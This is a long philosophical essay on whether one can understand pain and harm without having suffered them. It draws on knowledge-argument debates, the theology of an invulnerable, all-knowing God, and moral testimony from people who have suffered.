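Cath starts by pointing out that "Sherman knows what it is like to go to war" has the same grammatical form as "John knows where the best coffee is". On the standard analysis, John knows where the best coffee is if he knows a true answer to "Where is the best coffee?" By the same reasoning, someone knows what it is like to go to war if she knows, of some way of feeling, that it is a way it feels to go to war.

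But knowing a true answer isn't always enough. Suppose a friend shows Mary a photograph of the inside of a café and tells her it serves the best flat white in Norwich. Mary now knows a true answer to the question of where to find the best flat white, because she can point to the picture and say "there", but she still couldn't find the café. To know where it is in the sense that usually matters, she has to think of the place in a way that would help her get to it.

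Cath thinks that knowledge of experiences works similarly. Sherman knows many true answers to the question of how it feels to go to war, and she could have learned all of them from veterans. She lacks a phenomenal way of knowing those answers, which requires having had the feelings oneself. On this view, Lewis and Paul are right that testimony can't provide everything a veteran has, though Marlantes is right that it can provide a lot. A reviewer could reasonably praise Sherman's book for its knowledge of what war is like, even if a veteran could reasonably tell her that she doesn't know. Cath doesn't try to settle which of them would be literally correct.

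He also thinks that people can get closer to an experience than this contrast suggests, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Emily imagines being in a cave that Oscar is exploring, and starts to panic. If she then thinks that Oscar feels *like this*, she is using her own panic as a sample of his. This gives Cath three grades of knowledge:

| Grade | How the person thinks of the way war feels | Example |
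|---|---|---|
| Gold | Through her own experience of war | A veteran |
| Silver | Through other experiences of hers that feel similar in relevant ways | An ambulance officer who has faced badly injured and sometimes violent people |
| Bronze | Without drawing on any such experience | Someone who has only studied the subject |

The ambulance officer's job gives her silver only if she also talks to veterans, or reads Marlantes and Sherman, to find out which parts of her work resemble war. Her knowledge improves as the experiences she draws on get closer to war and as she learns more truths about how war feels. Cath imagines two people who have never fought but have both studied soldiers' guilt and shame. If only one of them has also learned about the comradeship and elation that soldiers can feel, she knows better than the other what war is like.

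The grades therefore don't rank people by how useful their knowledge is. In another of Cath's examples, Mary looks at a scan of someone who is seeing red, points to the brain state and concludes that *that* is how it feels. Her knowledge is bronze, and she learns almost nothing from it. Sherman's knowledge is also bronze, but she has far more of it. Marlantes has gold knowledge, but mainly of the war he fought in. A judge who has to sentence a traumatized veteran might learn more from someone who has listened to hundreds of soldiers and heard how differently they felt.

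Silver also carries a risk that bronze does not. If the officer picks the wrong part of her job as her sample, she will have a vivid but mistaken idea of war, and its vividness may stop her from checking it. Something like this may explain why familiarity was associated with lower accuracy in Israelashvili's studies.

Even so, the middle grade helps vulnerability accounts. It describes fairly precisely what Véliz thinks a physician does when he understands childbirth through other pains. Someone who had never felt anything unpleasant could not understand any harm this way, and could reach only the bronze grade.

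Cath's later book, *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), presents the puzzle as a tension between two plausible conditions. One is that a person knows what an experience is like only if she has had it, and the other is that she knows this only if she knows an answer to "What is it like?" The first makes such knowledge seem impossible to pass on, while the second makes it seem like ordinary knowledge of facts, which people pass on all the time. Cath still thinks it is knowledge of facts, but of a special kind that comes in degrees. He argues that people can have part of it without the experience, even about lives very different from their own. If he is right, Paul's rich man can know something of what it is like to be the woman in Ethiopia, provided he listens to her.

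### How much does one need to know to judge how bad something is?

Paul's best-known argument is about the choice to have a child. She thinks nobody can rationally make this choice by considering what being a parent would be like for them. People can't know what it is like until they have a child, so they can't assign it even an approximate value.

Cath replies that "know what it is like" has to mean the same thing throughout this argument. If it has the gold sense, only parents know what having a child is like, but it is doubtful that one needs such knowledge to roughly estimate its value. If it has the silver sense, one plausibly does need that knowledge, but someone who has looked after younger siblings may already have it. The argument for vulnerability has a similar weakness in its use of "grasp".

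The same reply applies to harms. A doctor who has had a bad toothache can probably make a rough estimate of how bad a kidney stone is, with help from patients who have had both. Such comparisons don't help a doctor who has never felt pain, because she has no similar experience to start from. Whether she is missing anything that matters morally depends on what a first pain would teach her.

### What a first pain might teach about reasons

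Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that it would teach her something about reasons as well as about sensation. He directs this against internalism about practical reasons. Internalists hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably connected to what she wants, or to what she would want if she thought clearly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

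1. Before Mary feels pain, she can know what causes it, how people behave when they are in it, and how much they want it to stop.
2. When she first feels pain, she learns why it is bad and why she shouldn't inflict it on others.
3. If internalism were true, her reasons concerning pain would depend on facts about what people want, and she could have known those facts already.
4. So internalism can't explain what she learns.

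Kahane thinks that the argument also makes trouble for other theories on which people's attitudes or choices create value.

An internalist can reply that Mary gains a new reason, not new knowledge. Before the burn she had no aversion to pain, and now she has one. That explains her new reason to avoid her own pain, but she may also change her mind about the past. Suppose that as a student she held a friend's hand in iced water for a bet and thought the friend was making a fuss. After burning her own hand, she thinks she had a strong reason to let go. What either of them wanted at the time hasn't changed, so if she has discovered a reason, it doesn't seem to have come from those wants. The internalist would have to say that she is reading her new aversion back into the past.

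The second premise matters most for the question of second-hand understanding, and several philosophers defend something like it. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, argues that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. He suggests, not very seriously, that doubters press a hand against a hot skillet. Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge*, argues that people can detect the badness of their own pain by introspection, much as they can tell that they have a headache.

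A sceptic can answer that pain is just another fact about the world, and that feeling it is only another way to detect it. Mary learns from the burn how burns feel, but she still has to judge that such a feeling is bad.

Even if Lee and Kinakin are right, they have described one way of learning that pain is bad, and there may be others. Someone can learn that it is raining by looking out the window or by hearing it from a friend who has just come in. To show that Mary was missing something important, we would have to identify a part of pain's badness that her friends could not have told her about.

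Whether testimony can fully teach why pain is bad depends on what makes it bad. If pain is bad because people dislike it, someone who doesn't know how pain feels could learn everything about why it is bad from others, since they can say how much they dislike it and show this by what they give up to avoid it. In *Pain, dislike and experience*, Kahane (2009) argues instead that pain is bad because of how it feels. On that view, someone who doesn't know how pain feels doesn't know what makes it bad, though she may still know that it is bad.

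Testimony can explain how a harm's effects make it bad, but it can explain little about why pain is bad in itself. A violinist with numb fingers can explain why the numbness is bad by describing her work and what she has lost, and a listener who has never been numb can follow the whole explanation. If someone asks her why pain is bad, she can say that it keeps her awake and stops her from playing. But pain would be bad even without these effects, and she can explain that only by saying that it hurts.

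### Has Mary learned anything new?

Philosophers who think that Mary learns no new fact have to explain why she seems to learn one. Lewis thought that she only gains abilities. For him, knowing what an experience is like means being able to imagine, remember and recognize it. Applying this view to Kahane's argument would mean that Mary already knew everything there was to know about the reasons to avoid pain, and that the burn only enabled her to imagine pain.

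*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that this proposal makes no progress against Jackson, because it leads back to the question his argument raised. Mørch thinks the proposal might work better against Kahane. When Mary says she now sees why pain is bad, she may be expressing a new attitude or urging others to avoid pain rather than reporting a discovery.

But an ability can matter even if it brings no new facts. If Véliz is right about imagination's role in moral decisions, a doctor who can't imagine pain lacks an ability that her colleagues use every day, and her patients may be worse off even though she isn't missing any facts.

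Other philosophers, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, think that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. She gains a phenomenal concept, which Lee defines as a concept that lets one think about what an experience is like. An example of John Perry's, which Mørch discusses, shows how thinking about a known fact in a new way could change what someone does. Perry imagines following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper who is making a mess, then noticing that the torn bag is in his own trolley. If he had forgotten his own name, he could believe "John Perry is making a mess" without straightening the bag, even though it describes the same spill as "I am making a mess." Similarly, Mary may have known all along that burns are bad, but only now think of it in a way that affects what she does. This view protects physicalism, but it doesn't show that her old way of knowing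 was good enough for acting well.

The third possibility is that Mary already knew from other people that pain is bad, and that only its vividness is new to her. She has heard people scream and beg for morphine. It would be absurd for her to say, after burning her hand, that she had never realized torture was wrong.

Mary did know that pain is bad, but Kahane's claim is about *why* it is bad. Someone can learn from a mathematician that a theorem is true without seeing why. If pain is bad because of how it feels, Mary was in a similar position before the burn. If it is bad only because people dislike it, she understood why from the start, and the objection is right that the burn added only vividness.

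Vividness may still help people judge, by stopping them from treating agony as a number on a chart. But Ruttan's work on past ordeals suggests that it fades. The philosopher Michael Tye, quoted in Atiq's *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, goes further about colour, saying that Mary may no longer know the exact shade of red a few moments after she turns away. If pain is anything like this, a doctor who had a kidney stone ten years ago knows what it was like in a much weaker sense than she did at the time, and she may have more in common with a colleague who has never felt pain than either of them thinks.

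### Why people avoid pain

Mørch argues that a first pain would also teach Mary why people in fact try to avoid it, whether or not they ought to. She calls this the explanatory knowledge argument, and like Jackson she uses it against physicalism:

1. People can know all physical facts without having any particular experience.
2. There are some explanatory facts that they can't know without the relevant experience.
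3. So some facts are not physical.

The second premise needs the most defence. Everyone tries to avoid pain unless they have another motive, such as cleaning a wound. Scientists explain patterns like this by appealing to deeper ones, until they reach the basic laws of physics, which nobody can explain. Mørch thinks pain is different. Once Mary has burned her hand, she doesn't ask why something that feels like *this* makes people pull away. She finds it hard even to conceive of agony that makes people want more of it simply because of how it feels.

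Mørch also imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can tell from this one experience that she and everyone else will try to avoid such a feeling. A scientist would normally need to observe many cases to learn this.

One objection comes from pain asymbolia, a disorder in which people report feeling pain that doesn't bother them. Mørch replies that her claim is about ordinary pain, which combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, and that these patients have only the sensation. A critic may then suspect that the claim is true by definition, since a feeling that nobody minded would hardly count as unpleasant. Mørch answers that Mary can pick out the feeling as "this", without describing what it makes people do, and that the connection between the feeling and what people do still seems inevitable.

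Mørch thinks her argument has an advantage over one based on Kahane's, because someone who doesn't believe in moral facts could still accept hers. But Kahane's claim matters more for a doctor, who could understand perfectly why a patient is trying to escape his pain and still not see why she should help him.

A doctor who has never felt pain could also manage without Mørch's kind of understanding. She can learn how strongly people avoid different pains and what they will give up to be rid of them, and plan her treatment around that. Engineers likewise build safe bridges although nobody can say why the most basic laws of physics hold. Maya would have an advantage only with a pain she has felt herself. If a new drug causes a pain that neither of them has had, both will have to ask the patients.

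### A doctor deciding on pain relief

Suppose a doctor has never felt pain. She has treated thousands of people in pain, knows the research thoroughly, and wants her patients to suffer less. She lacks only first-hand knowledge of how pain feels.

A doctor who has never felt pain would make most of the same decisions as any good doctor. When a man with a broken leg rates his pain at nine out of ten, she gives him morphine. She bases the dose on his weight, kidney function and breathing, and asks him to rate the pain again after a few minutes. When a dying woman has to choose between more relief and being awake for her son's visit, the doctor asks which she would prefer. The woman can answer from her own experience of the pain, so the doctor doesn't need to know how it feels.

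With some patients, the doctor might even do better than a colleague who has felt pain. A man says that his back pain is ten out of ten while he laughs at something on his phone. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* points out that people can be in pain without showing it, and that a good actor can fake it. The colleague may decide that she couldn't laugh with pain that bad, and so send him home. But he may have had the pain for years and learned to laugh through it. The doctor who has never felt pain can't make this comparison, so she has to go by what she knows about patients like him.

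The doctor is more likely to make mistakes about small things that nobody has studied. Suppose a patient is due a second dose, and the doctor wants to finish her notes first, which will take 40 minutes. A colleague who remembers lying in bed waiting for a nurse may get up at once. The doctor would do the same if she stopped to think about 40 minutes of severe pain, but nothing prompts her to. Danziger's patients did worst when they had neither a face nor a description to guide them. A rule that nobody in severe pain waits longer than ten minutes would probably work well on the ward, but it would not cover other delays, or clumsy ways of moving someone, that she hadn't thought to make rules about.

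The hardest decisions are about patients who can't say what they want. Suppose a doctor who has never felt pain is treating a confused old man with a broken hip. More morphine would ease his pain but increase the risk that he stops breathing, and she has to decide how much risk an hour of relief is worth. If other people with broken hips have told researchers what risks they would accept, she can use their answers, and a colleague who has felt pain should use them too. If nobody has asked them, the colleague can remember the worst pain she has had and judge what she would have risked to end it. Her memory is a poor guide to what this patient would accept, but the first doctor has no memory of pain to use.

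Jefferson (2019), in *The Moral Significance of Empathy*, would say that she is missing something in every one of these cases. He argues that testimony and inference let us know only what someone is feeling, whereas affective empathy also lets us know how strong our reason to help is. He has to answer critics who think empathy distorts this judgement by making us care too much about the person we empathize with. That could easily happen on a busy ward, where relief for one patient means a delay for another.

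Jefferson's claim also seems too strong about testimony. A patient who says she would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying to be free of her pain tonight has told her doctor a good deal about how strong the reason to help her is. Jefferson could reply that she has only said how much she wants the pain to stop, and that the doctor can't tell whether it is bad enough to justify wanting that so much. This reply fails if pain is bad because people dislike it, since the doctor then has nothing further to learn. But if pain is bad because of how it feels, a doctor who has felt pain is better placed to judge how bad hers is.

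The size of this advantage is less clear. Atiq thinks people who are indifferent to suffering are ignorant of something they could know only by being directly aware of it. But he accepts that nobody can be directly aware of another person's suffering, and that the distress people feel in sympathy only approximates it. The colleague who once had a kidney stone doesn't know how the old man's hip feels either. Her pain may have been something like his, but she would need him, or someone who has broken a hip, to tell her how similar it was.

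## Could a being that nothing can harm understand harm?

Every human being suffers in some way. Even a doctor who has never felt pain has been frightened, lonely or bereaved. But philosophers of religion have long discussed a being that might not suffer at all. Many Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers have held that God knows everything, that nothing can hurt him, and that he responds to human suffering better than anyone else could. If such a being is possible, then moral skill does not in general require the capacity to be harmed, though it might in human beings.

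### Compassion without the feeling

Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk who later became archbishop, saw a difficulty in this view, which he discusses in the eighth chapter of his *Proslogion*, *How he is compassionate and passionless*. To be compassionate, he says, is to have a heart made wretched by sympathy for the wretched. God is passionless, so he feels no sympathy and therefore seems not to be compassionate. Yet wretched people receive great consolation from God, and Anselm wonders where it could come from if God has no compassion.

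Anselm answers that God is compassionate in our experience but not in his own being. When God looks on people in their misery, they receive what Anselm calls "the effect of compassion", but God does not feel compassion. God saves the wretched and spares people who have sinned against him, as a compassionate person would, but sympathy does not move him to do it.

If Anselm is right, a good response to suffering doesn't require affective empathy. This is easy to believe of people too, since a surgeon who calmly sets a child's broken arm gives her the effect of compassion, whatever he feels. Anselm's view also counts against the suggestion that only someone who will die can properly console the dying, since he thinks the wretched draw consolation from a being who can't suffer. But some believers may be consoled because they think God feels for them, and Anselm would have to say they are mistaken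 about why God helps them.

But a skilled moral response requires more than good effects. Rain that ends a drought relieves hungry people, but it isn't compassionate. Anselm's God differs from the rain because he sees that people are wretched. In the chapter, Anselm assumes this without explaining how a being that nothing has ever troubled could recognize wretchedness. About nine hundred years later, the philosopher David Blumenfeld argued that such a being could not fully understand wretchedness.

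### Blumenfeld's argument

Blumenfeld published his argument in 1978. It concerns a God who is necessarily all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, meaning that he could not have been otherwise. As Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An all-knowing being fully understands every concept, including fear, frustration and despair.
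2. Nobody fully understands fear, frustration and despair without having experienced them.
3. A being that is necessarily all-powerful can't experience them, because they involve weakness.
4. So no being is both all-knowing and necessarily all-powerful.

The third premise is plausible at least for fear on one's own behalf, since a being that can prevent anything has nothing to fear. The second premise is the contestable one. It applies David Lewis's claim about the smell of a skunk to states that matter much more.

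Nagasawa points out that the second premise has to be a necessary truth. If it merely happened to be true, an all-powerful God could make it false, and then he could understand fear without having felt it. Evidence about human beings therefore can't establish the premise. Psychologists might find that everyone who understands fear has been afraid, but that would show only how people come to understand it. (Some philosophers think God can do even what is logically impossible, in which case the argument fails immediately.)

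The conclusion is also narrower than it may seem, because the first two premises are about *full* understanding. A God who had never been afraid might lack what Cath calls a phenomenal way of knowing fear and still know more about it than any psychiatrist. He would not be all-knowing, but he might know enough to comfort a frightened child.

A parallel argument holds that a perfectly good God can't have an evil desire, and so can't know what it is like to have one. Plato would presumably not have been persuaded, since his good judge understands injustice without any experience of it in himself.

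### Getting the concept another way

The philosopher Torin Alter replied to Blumenfeld in 2002 by describing ways God could have the concept of fear without having been afraid. Nagasawa rejects all of them, mostly because they conflict with traditional beliefs about God. Those conflicts matter less if the question is only whether an invulnerable being could understand harm.

Alter suggests that God could be acquainted with the components of fear and work out what they would be like together, much as an obstetrician is supposed to understand labour by combining and enlarging pains of his own. Nagasawa replies that it isn't clear what the components of fear are, or whether it has any. He adds that in traditional theology God doesn't work things out. Thomas Aquinas, for instance, held that God sees everything at once. An invulnerable being of some other kind might be able to work out what fear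 is like, but one component of fear is presumably its unpleasantness. The being would either have to feel that unpleasantness, and so suffer a little, or leave out much of what makes fear bad.

Alter also imagines a man who has never seen red. While he sleeps, a surgeon puts his brain in the state it would have been in if he had seen red. He wakes with a false memory of the colour and knows what red looks like. Frank Jackson, who invented Mary, accepts cases like this and so denies that people must have had an experience to understand it. Alter thinks God could give himself a similar memory of fear.

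Nagasawa objects that God has no brain to change, and that a false memory seems to involve a false belief, which an all-knowing being can't have. Alter had anticipated the second objection and said that God would know the "memory" didn't come from any real fear. Nagasawa doubts that this removes the false belief.

His best objection is to the comparison itself. The surgeon puts the man's brain into the state it would have been in if he had seen red, which makes sense because he could have seen red. To describe God's case the same way, Alter would have to suppose that God could have been afraid, which Blumenfeld denies.

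This objection shows the difference between having suffered and being able to suffer. The sleeping man is good evidence that someone can know what an experience is like without having had it, so Blumenfeld's second premise looks false as it stands. But he could replace it with a weaker one, that only a being *capable* of fear can fully understand fear. The sleeping man is not a counterexample to that premise. It would also support Blumenfeld's argument just as well, because he thinks God isn't even capable of fear, and it is close to the premise that vulnerability accounts rely on.

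### A God who feels what creatures feel

Alter's remaining suggestion is that God perceives human minds directly. If a woman dwells on her fear in silent prayer, God perceives the fear itself and learns from it what fear is. Nagasawa gives several reasons why theists should not accept this. Early Christians defended the doctrine of impassibility, which he takes to mean that God can't perceive human suffering in this way. God is also supposed to depend on nothing outside himself, but he would then depend on frightened people for part of his knowledge. And if nobody had ever been afraid, he would not have been all-knowing.

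In her 2008 paper *Omnisubjectivity*, Linda Zagzebski defends a much more ambitious version of the idea. She argues that a God who knows everything must be able to distinguish Mary's experience before she leaves the black-and-white room from her experience afterwards. He has to grasp what the difference consists in, not just that they differ, and Zagzebski thinks he can do this only by taking on both experiences. She concludes that God perfectly grasps every conscious state of every creature, including dogs, bats and fish, from that creature's own point of view. She calls this property omnisubjectivity.

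She models God's empathy on human empathy. When a woman empathizes with a friend whose mother has died, she takes up the friend's perspective and acquires a copy of her grief, including any anger and guilt in it. She remains aware that the grief is a copy and that she is not her friend. In her account, God does perfectly what people do badly, and does it for every conscious state, not only emotions.

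Zagzebski thinks a copy of a judgement is not a judgement, so God can represent a man's belief that he is in danger without believing it himself. But she thinks anyone who copies an emotion has that emotion, and that the same is true, or very nearly true, of sensations. A perfect copy also matches the original in strength. So when a child is terrified, her God feels terror as strong as the child's, although he doesn't think anything threatens him.

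This answers Blumenfeld by giving up the third premise. Zagzebski's God understands fear because he feels the fear of everyone who is afraid. It is hard to see how he could still be beyond harm. Nobody can injure or kill him, but if pain is bad because of how it feels, a being that feels all pain must be worse off for it. He knows that the pain is a copy, but if a man could catch his brother's headache, knowing where it came from would not make it hurt less. Zagzebski's paper doesn't address whether omnisubjectivity is compatible with God's other traditional attributes.

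Zagzebski describes an even closer connection in her later book, *Omnisubjectivity* (2023), where God is present in a person's pain and grasps it as that person does. More recently, she has concluded that God is a "co-subject" of every conscious state she has. Hasker, in a 2025 work also titled *Omnisubjectivity*, finds it surprising that anyone would propose an essential attribute of the Christian God that the early Church Fathers had never heard of.

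Despair is a difficult case for Zagzebski. In a review of *Omnisubjectivity*, Renz includes an addict's hopelessness among the states that Zagzebski's God knows from the inside. Despair is so bad partly because the addict can see no way out. God copies that conviction without sharing it, and may know that she will recover. Zagzebski can say that he holds the copy at one level of consciousness and his own knowledge at another. But despair felt alongside the knowledge that she will recover may not be quite what the addict feels, because she lacks that knowledge.

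*On Omnisubjectivity* raises the worry that, if subjective states can't be reduced to objective ones, no being could have a perfect first-person grasp of all of them, just as no being could change the past. The article also distinguishes several things that Zagzebski's term "omnisubjectivity" might cover: knowing every truth that people express with the word "I", taking up every creature's perspective, or grasping how every experience feels. A God with only the first kind of knowledge could know everything a frightened woman truly says about herself without feeling afraid. He would remain invulnerable, but he might still lack what Blumenfeld said he lacked.

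Christians can also answer that God became a man and suffered. Nagasawa doubts that God would have needed to do this to understand fear. In any case, on this answer God understands suffering because he has suffered.

### Is "I could suffer this too" necessary?

Nussbaum (2001), in *Upheavals of Thought*, considers the invulnerable God through her account of compassion. She holds that emotions are judgements that things outside a person's control matter to that person's flourishing. Her chapter *Compassion* starts from Aristotle's account of pity and keeps his requirements that the suffering be serious and undeserved, but she argues that the onlooker need not expect anything similar to befall herself or someone she loves. Nussbaum replaces that expectation with what she calls the eudaimonistic judgement, from the Greek word for flourishing, that the sufferer is an important part of one's own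 goals and projects, someone whose good is worth promoting for its own sake.

She tests Aristotle's condition on gods and admits that the familiar examples are tricky. The Greek gods often understand human pain poorly because they feel so little of their own. Zeus does weep over a dead warrior, Sarpedon, but Sarpedon is his son. The Christian God suffers both himself and through his son, and the bodhisattva of Buddhist tradition has suffered the ills he pities, even if he no longer expects to suffer any. All of these figures therefore meet Aristotle's condition.

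Nussbaum therefore relies on an imagined case. She says a truly omniscient God ought to know what suffering means to people without thinking of any risk to himself, and a truly loving God would care about it without that thought. But people find it hard to care about strangers except through what they already care about, and the thought that they too could go hungry helps them see hungry strangers as people who matter. Another of her examples is a man with children of his own who refused to take part in a mass shooting of Jews, including children, during the Second World War.

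Nussbaum thinks the thought "I could suffer this too" helps humans feel compassion, and is often indispensable to them, but isn't part of compassion itself. Her argument is stronger on caring than on understanding. An omniscient God "ought to know" the significance of suffering by definition, but Blumenfeld would reply that a being that can't suffer isn't omniscient. Nussbaum also grants that a stranger with no experience of such suffering may find it hard even to recognize it as suffering.

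Nussbaum thinks that a God who couldn't lose anything, but who thought it terrible that people starve, would have full compassion. She doesn't think an ache or a lump in the throat is needed as well. She does think that the Stoic sage, who has nothing to fear, has only a cool, distant concern for others. The Stoics followed Socrates, who, as Nussbaum notes, held that a good person can't be harmed. They thought that hunger, illness and bereavement don't affect what really matters, so a sage consoles a grieving man as he would console a child who had lost a toy. The sage is invulnerable because he thinks such losses unimportant, and he therefore underrates them in other people too, a mistake that a God who thought starvation terrible would not make.

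Nussbaum also says that a compassionate God would have become vulnerable "in the person of another". On her account, compassion means treating someone else's misfortune as affecting one's own flourishing, so a God who loves people can be made worse off through them. Her account therefore doesn't describe a compassionate being that nothing can harm. Vulnerability accounts usually hold that a being must be open to harm before it can care about others, but Nussbaum's God is open to harm only because he cares about them.

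Another of her examples shows why feeling what others feel isn't enough to understand harm. A woman in rural India is badly undernourished and has had almost no schooling. She has never known good health, and she thinks her life is going well. The development workers who hear about her are right to feel compassion for her, because compassion depends on the onlooker's best judgement of what is happening to someone, even if the sufferer disagrees. If Zagzebski's God knew only what he copied from this woman, he would feel her contentment and find nothing wrong. To see the harm, he has to know what food and schooling would have given her, and he can know that without feeling anything.

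### A matter of concepts or of human psychology?

If vulnerability is part of the concept of understanding harm, an invulnerable being that understood harm would be as impossible as a married bachelor. But if the link is only psychological, and people just happen to learn about harm by being vulnerable to it, such a being is possible.

For much of what there is to understand about a harm, the link between understanding it and being vulnerable to it seems to be psychological. The idea of knowing that hunger stunts children, or that this is a disaster for them, doesn't require the knower to be able to go hungry. But on Zagzebski's account, God knows how hunger feels by having the feeling, and Alter's other routes to this knowledge either involve some of the unpleasantness or assume that God could have felt it. That is some evidence, though not proof, that nobody can fully know how suffering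 feels without being able to feel something like it.

Even if that link is conceptual, it is a link with feeling rather than danger. Zagzebski's God isn't precarious, since he can't die, run down or lose anything he needs, but he knows exactly how dread feels. The theological case therefore supports Véliz, who requires sentience, more than it supports those who think a being must have its own survival at stake.

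These arguments give very little support to the idea that an invulnerable being could learn about harm as people do. The God they describe perceives minds directly, or just knows what is in them. Zagzebski contrasts this with the human method of imagining oneself in another person's situation, guided by what that person says and does and how similar the two people seem. This method can go wrong at every step, and even a correct guess isn't knowledge if it was only luck.

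On Zagzebski's account of prayer, an omnisubjective God would know a prayer from the moment someone first felt the need for it, through her struggle to find words, and would know what she meant even if she chose the wrong ones. When the woman in labour says "fine", such a God would already know that she is terrified, whereas the obstetrician has to ask her and then decide whether to believe the answer.

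## When is the sufferer's word enough, and what if there is none?

People who respond to harm usually have to ask about it. They mostly ask for facts, such as where it hurts or what happened last time. But sometimes the answer is a moral judgement, for example that a remark was cruel or that a manager treats women unfairly. Philosophers call this moral testimony when the listener believes the judgement because someone else has made it, and they disagree about how far an adult should rely on it. The disagreement matters here because people who have not suffered a harm often can't see for themselves that it is one.

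### Peter and his housemates

The philosopher Karen Jones gave the debate its best-known example in her 1999 paper *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*. As Wiland (1999) retells it in a review, Peter has lived for two years in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous vote. Several times, other members have turned down men they thought were sexist. Peter firmly opposes sexism and racism but isn't good at recognizing them. He can spot blatant cases, and he sometimes sees a subtler one once someone explains it, but the explanation doesn't help him with the next one. When he can't see why the women call a candidate sexist, he thinks it would be irresponsible to take their word for it, and he eventually moves out. Jones thinks he should have believed the women.

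Peter cares about sexism and would act against it, but he fails to notice it. Jones, quoted in Chamberlain's *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (2024), writes that some people have "richer experiences with certain types of moral problems" because of their social position "or choice". She doesn't think that oppressed people always understand society best. If people can gain the relevant experience by choice, a man who had spent ten years handling complaints of sexism might spot it better than Peter, even if he had never suffered it himself.

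Wiland doubts that Peter would be borrowing any moral knowledge. Suppose a candidate asks the men about the rent and the women about the cooking, and Peter misses it. If a housemate points it out, Peter can condemn it himself, because he already believes that treating men and women differently is usually unjust. He has taken only a fact on trust, and nobody objects to that. In her *Reply to Wiland* (1999), Jones answers that nearly all the norms for how people deal with one another differ for men and women. Peter would find differences everywhere and still need someone to tell him which were sexist.

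If Wiland is right, much of what a poor observer lacks is ordinary fact, which makes second-hand understanding more feasible. On Jones's view, the observer also needs other people's judgement about which facts matter.

Wiland also thinks that Peter could have believed the women and still moved out because he preferred a house that decided by majority vote. Wiland would rather talk about moral advice. In his version, Peter lives in a house that decides by majority vote and likes a candidate, but notices that others don't. He asks a housemate he trusts, who says the man seemed a bit sexist, though she can't be sure, and that it would be wisest to pass him over. Peter votes no, letting her judgement decide what he does as well as what he believes.

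Jones replies that the Peter in her example left because he wanted no part in unjust decisions, so he would have stayed if he had believed the women. She adds that an adviser usually has to know a lot about the person she is advising, so advice mainly suits people who are close. Strangers can testify, though, and what they say may help someone act well years later. Much of what people learn about harm comes from strangers. The social workers whose brief Justice Souter cited in the strip-search case told him what such searches had done to other children, without advising him how to vote.

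### Hurts that outsiders can't imagine

The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued in *Moral Deference* (1992), seven years before Jones, that good will and imagination are not enough to understand the hurts of a despised group. Someone who grows up in such a group learns to expect contempt, and this shapes how each new insult feels. An outsider who imagines receiving the same insult imagines it without that history. Thomas concluded that outsiders owe a hearing to members of the group who speak carefully about such experiences, and should not discount their accounts because they differ from what an outsider would have imagined.

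Thomas's outsiders can be hurt like anyone else, and many have been. But their own hurts are a poor guide to the sufferer's, because those hurts lack the history that gives the sufferer's its force.

In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams argue that outsiders have a duty not just to hear but to believe marginalized people who testify about their own experience of marginalization, unless something overrides that duty. In their main example, a non-binary person tells a restaurant owner that it is harmful to mark an all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien, however kindly the owner meant it. Pearlman and Williams think the owner should believe this, but that he may have a duty to take the sign down even if he isn't convinced. They call this actional deference. So a person can sometimes respond properly to a harm that he doesn't understand and isn't sure exists.

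Chamberlain helped to teach a philosophy course in an English prison, where a prisoner he calls Nick told him it was a real injustice that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years. Chamberlain believed him, although Nick gave no reasons. An outsider who tried to imagine Nick's situation would probably imagine going without eggs, which isn't so bad. Only someone who has lived under other people's control for years can know what it is like when they withhold something so cheap and ordinary. Chamberlain thinks we can't expect people in Nick's position to be able to give reasons for judgements like this, and that we should start by trusting them.

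Deferring to sufferers can also cause problems. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) sets out the philosopher's objections to the custom, common among activists and academics, of deferring to whoever belongs to an oppressed group. He thinks it caricatures marginalized people and gives too much power to the elite among them. For example, a university that wants to know about prisons may ask a professor who has never been inside one but is the same race as most prisoners.

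A sufferer's word is also better evidence on some questions than on others. A man with back pain knows better than his surgeon how bad the pain is and what it keeps him from doing, but he may be wrong about its cause and probably doesn't know whether an operation would help. Nick's word is good evidence of what it is like to go without, but weaker evidence of whether the kitchen could have afforded eggs.

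### Knowing that it is wrong and knowing why

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks that even trustworthy moral testimony doesn't provide moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong. She is concerned with what she calls pure moral testimony, which gives a verdict without reasons. If a friend I have good grounds to trust tells me, correctly, that eating meat is wrong, I may come to know that it is wrong, but I still don't grasp why.

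For Hills, this grasp is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a candidate's behaviour was sexist can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can reach the verdict from the facts, pick out the supporting facts when given the verdict, and do both in similar but not identical cases. Peter can sometimes follow an explanation, but he can't apply it to a new case. Hills thinks people acquire such abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim, and usually can't teach them to others just by explaining.

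Hills thinks moral understanding is worth wanting because it lets people judge new cases correctly and do the right thing for the right reason. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but in her view his action has no moral worth, because he isn't responding to what makes it right. She accepts that people with poor judgement, such as Peter, may do better to trust someone else's.

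Hills also reports a reply by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who thinks there is nothing wrong with trusting moral testimony as such. According to Sliwa, some cases seem odd because the person asking doesn't know something basic, such as whether it is wrong to kill innocent people. Others seem odd because the question is so disputed that nobody is a reliable source, or because someone seems to be avoiding responsibility. She thinks moral testimony can be an invaluable source of knowledge when these features are absent. Hills agrees that these features explain part of the oddness but isn't sure they explain all of it.

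Sliwa's point applies well to harm. We would worry about a doctor who asked a nurse whether it was wrong to leave a man in agony for no reason, but we would think better of one who asked whether a particular patient found it humiliating to have students in the room.

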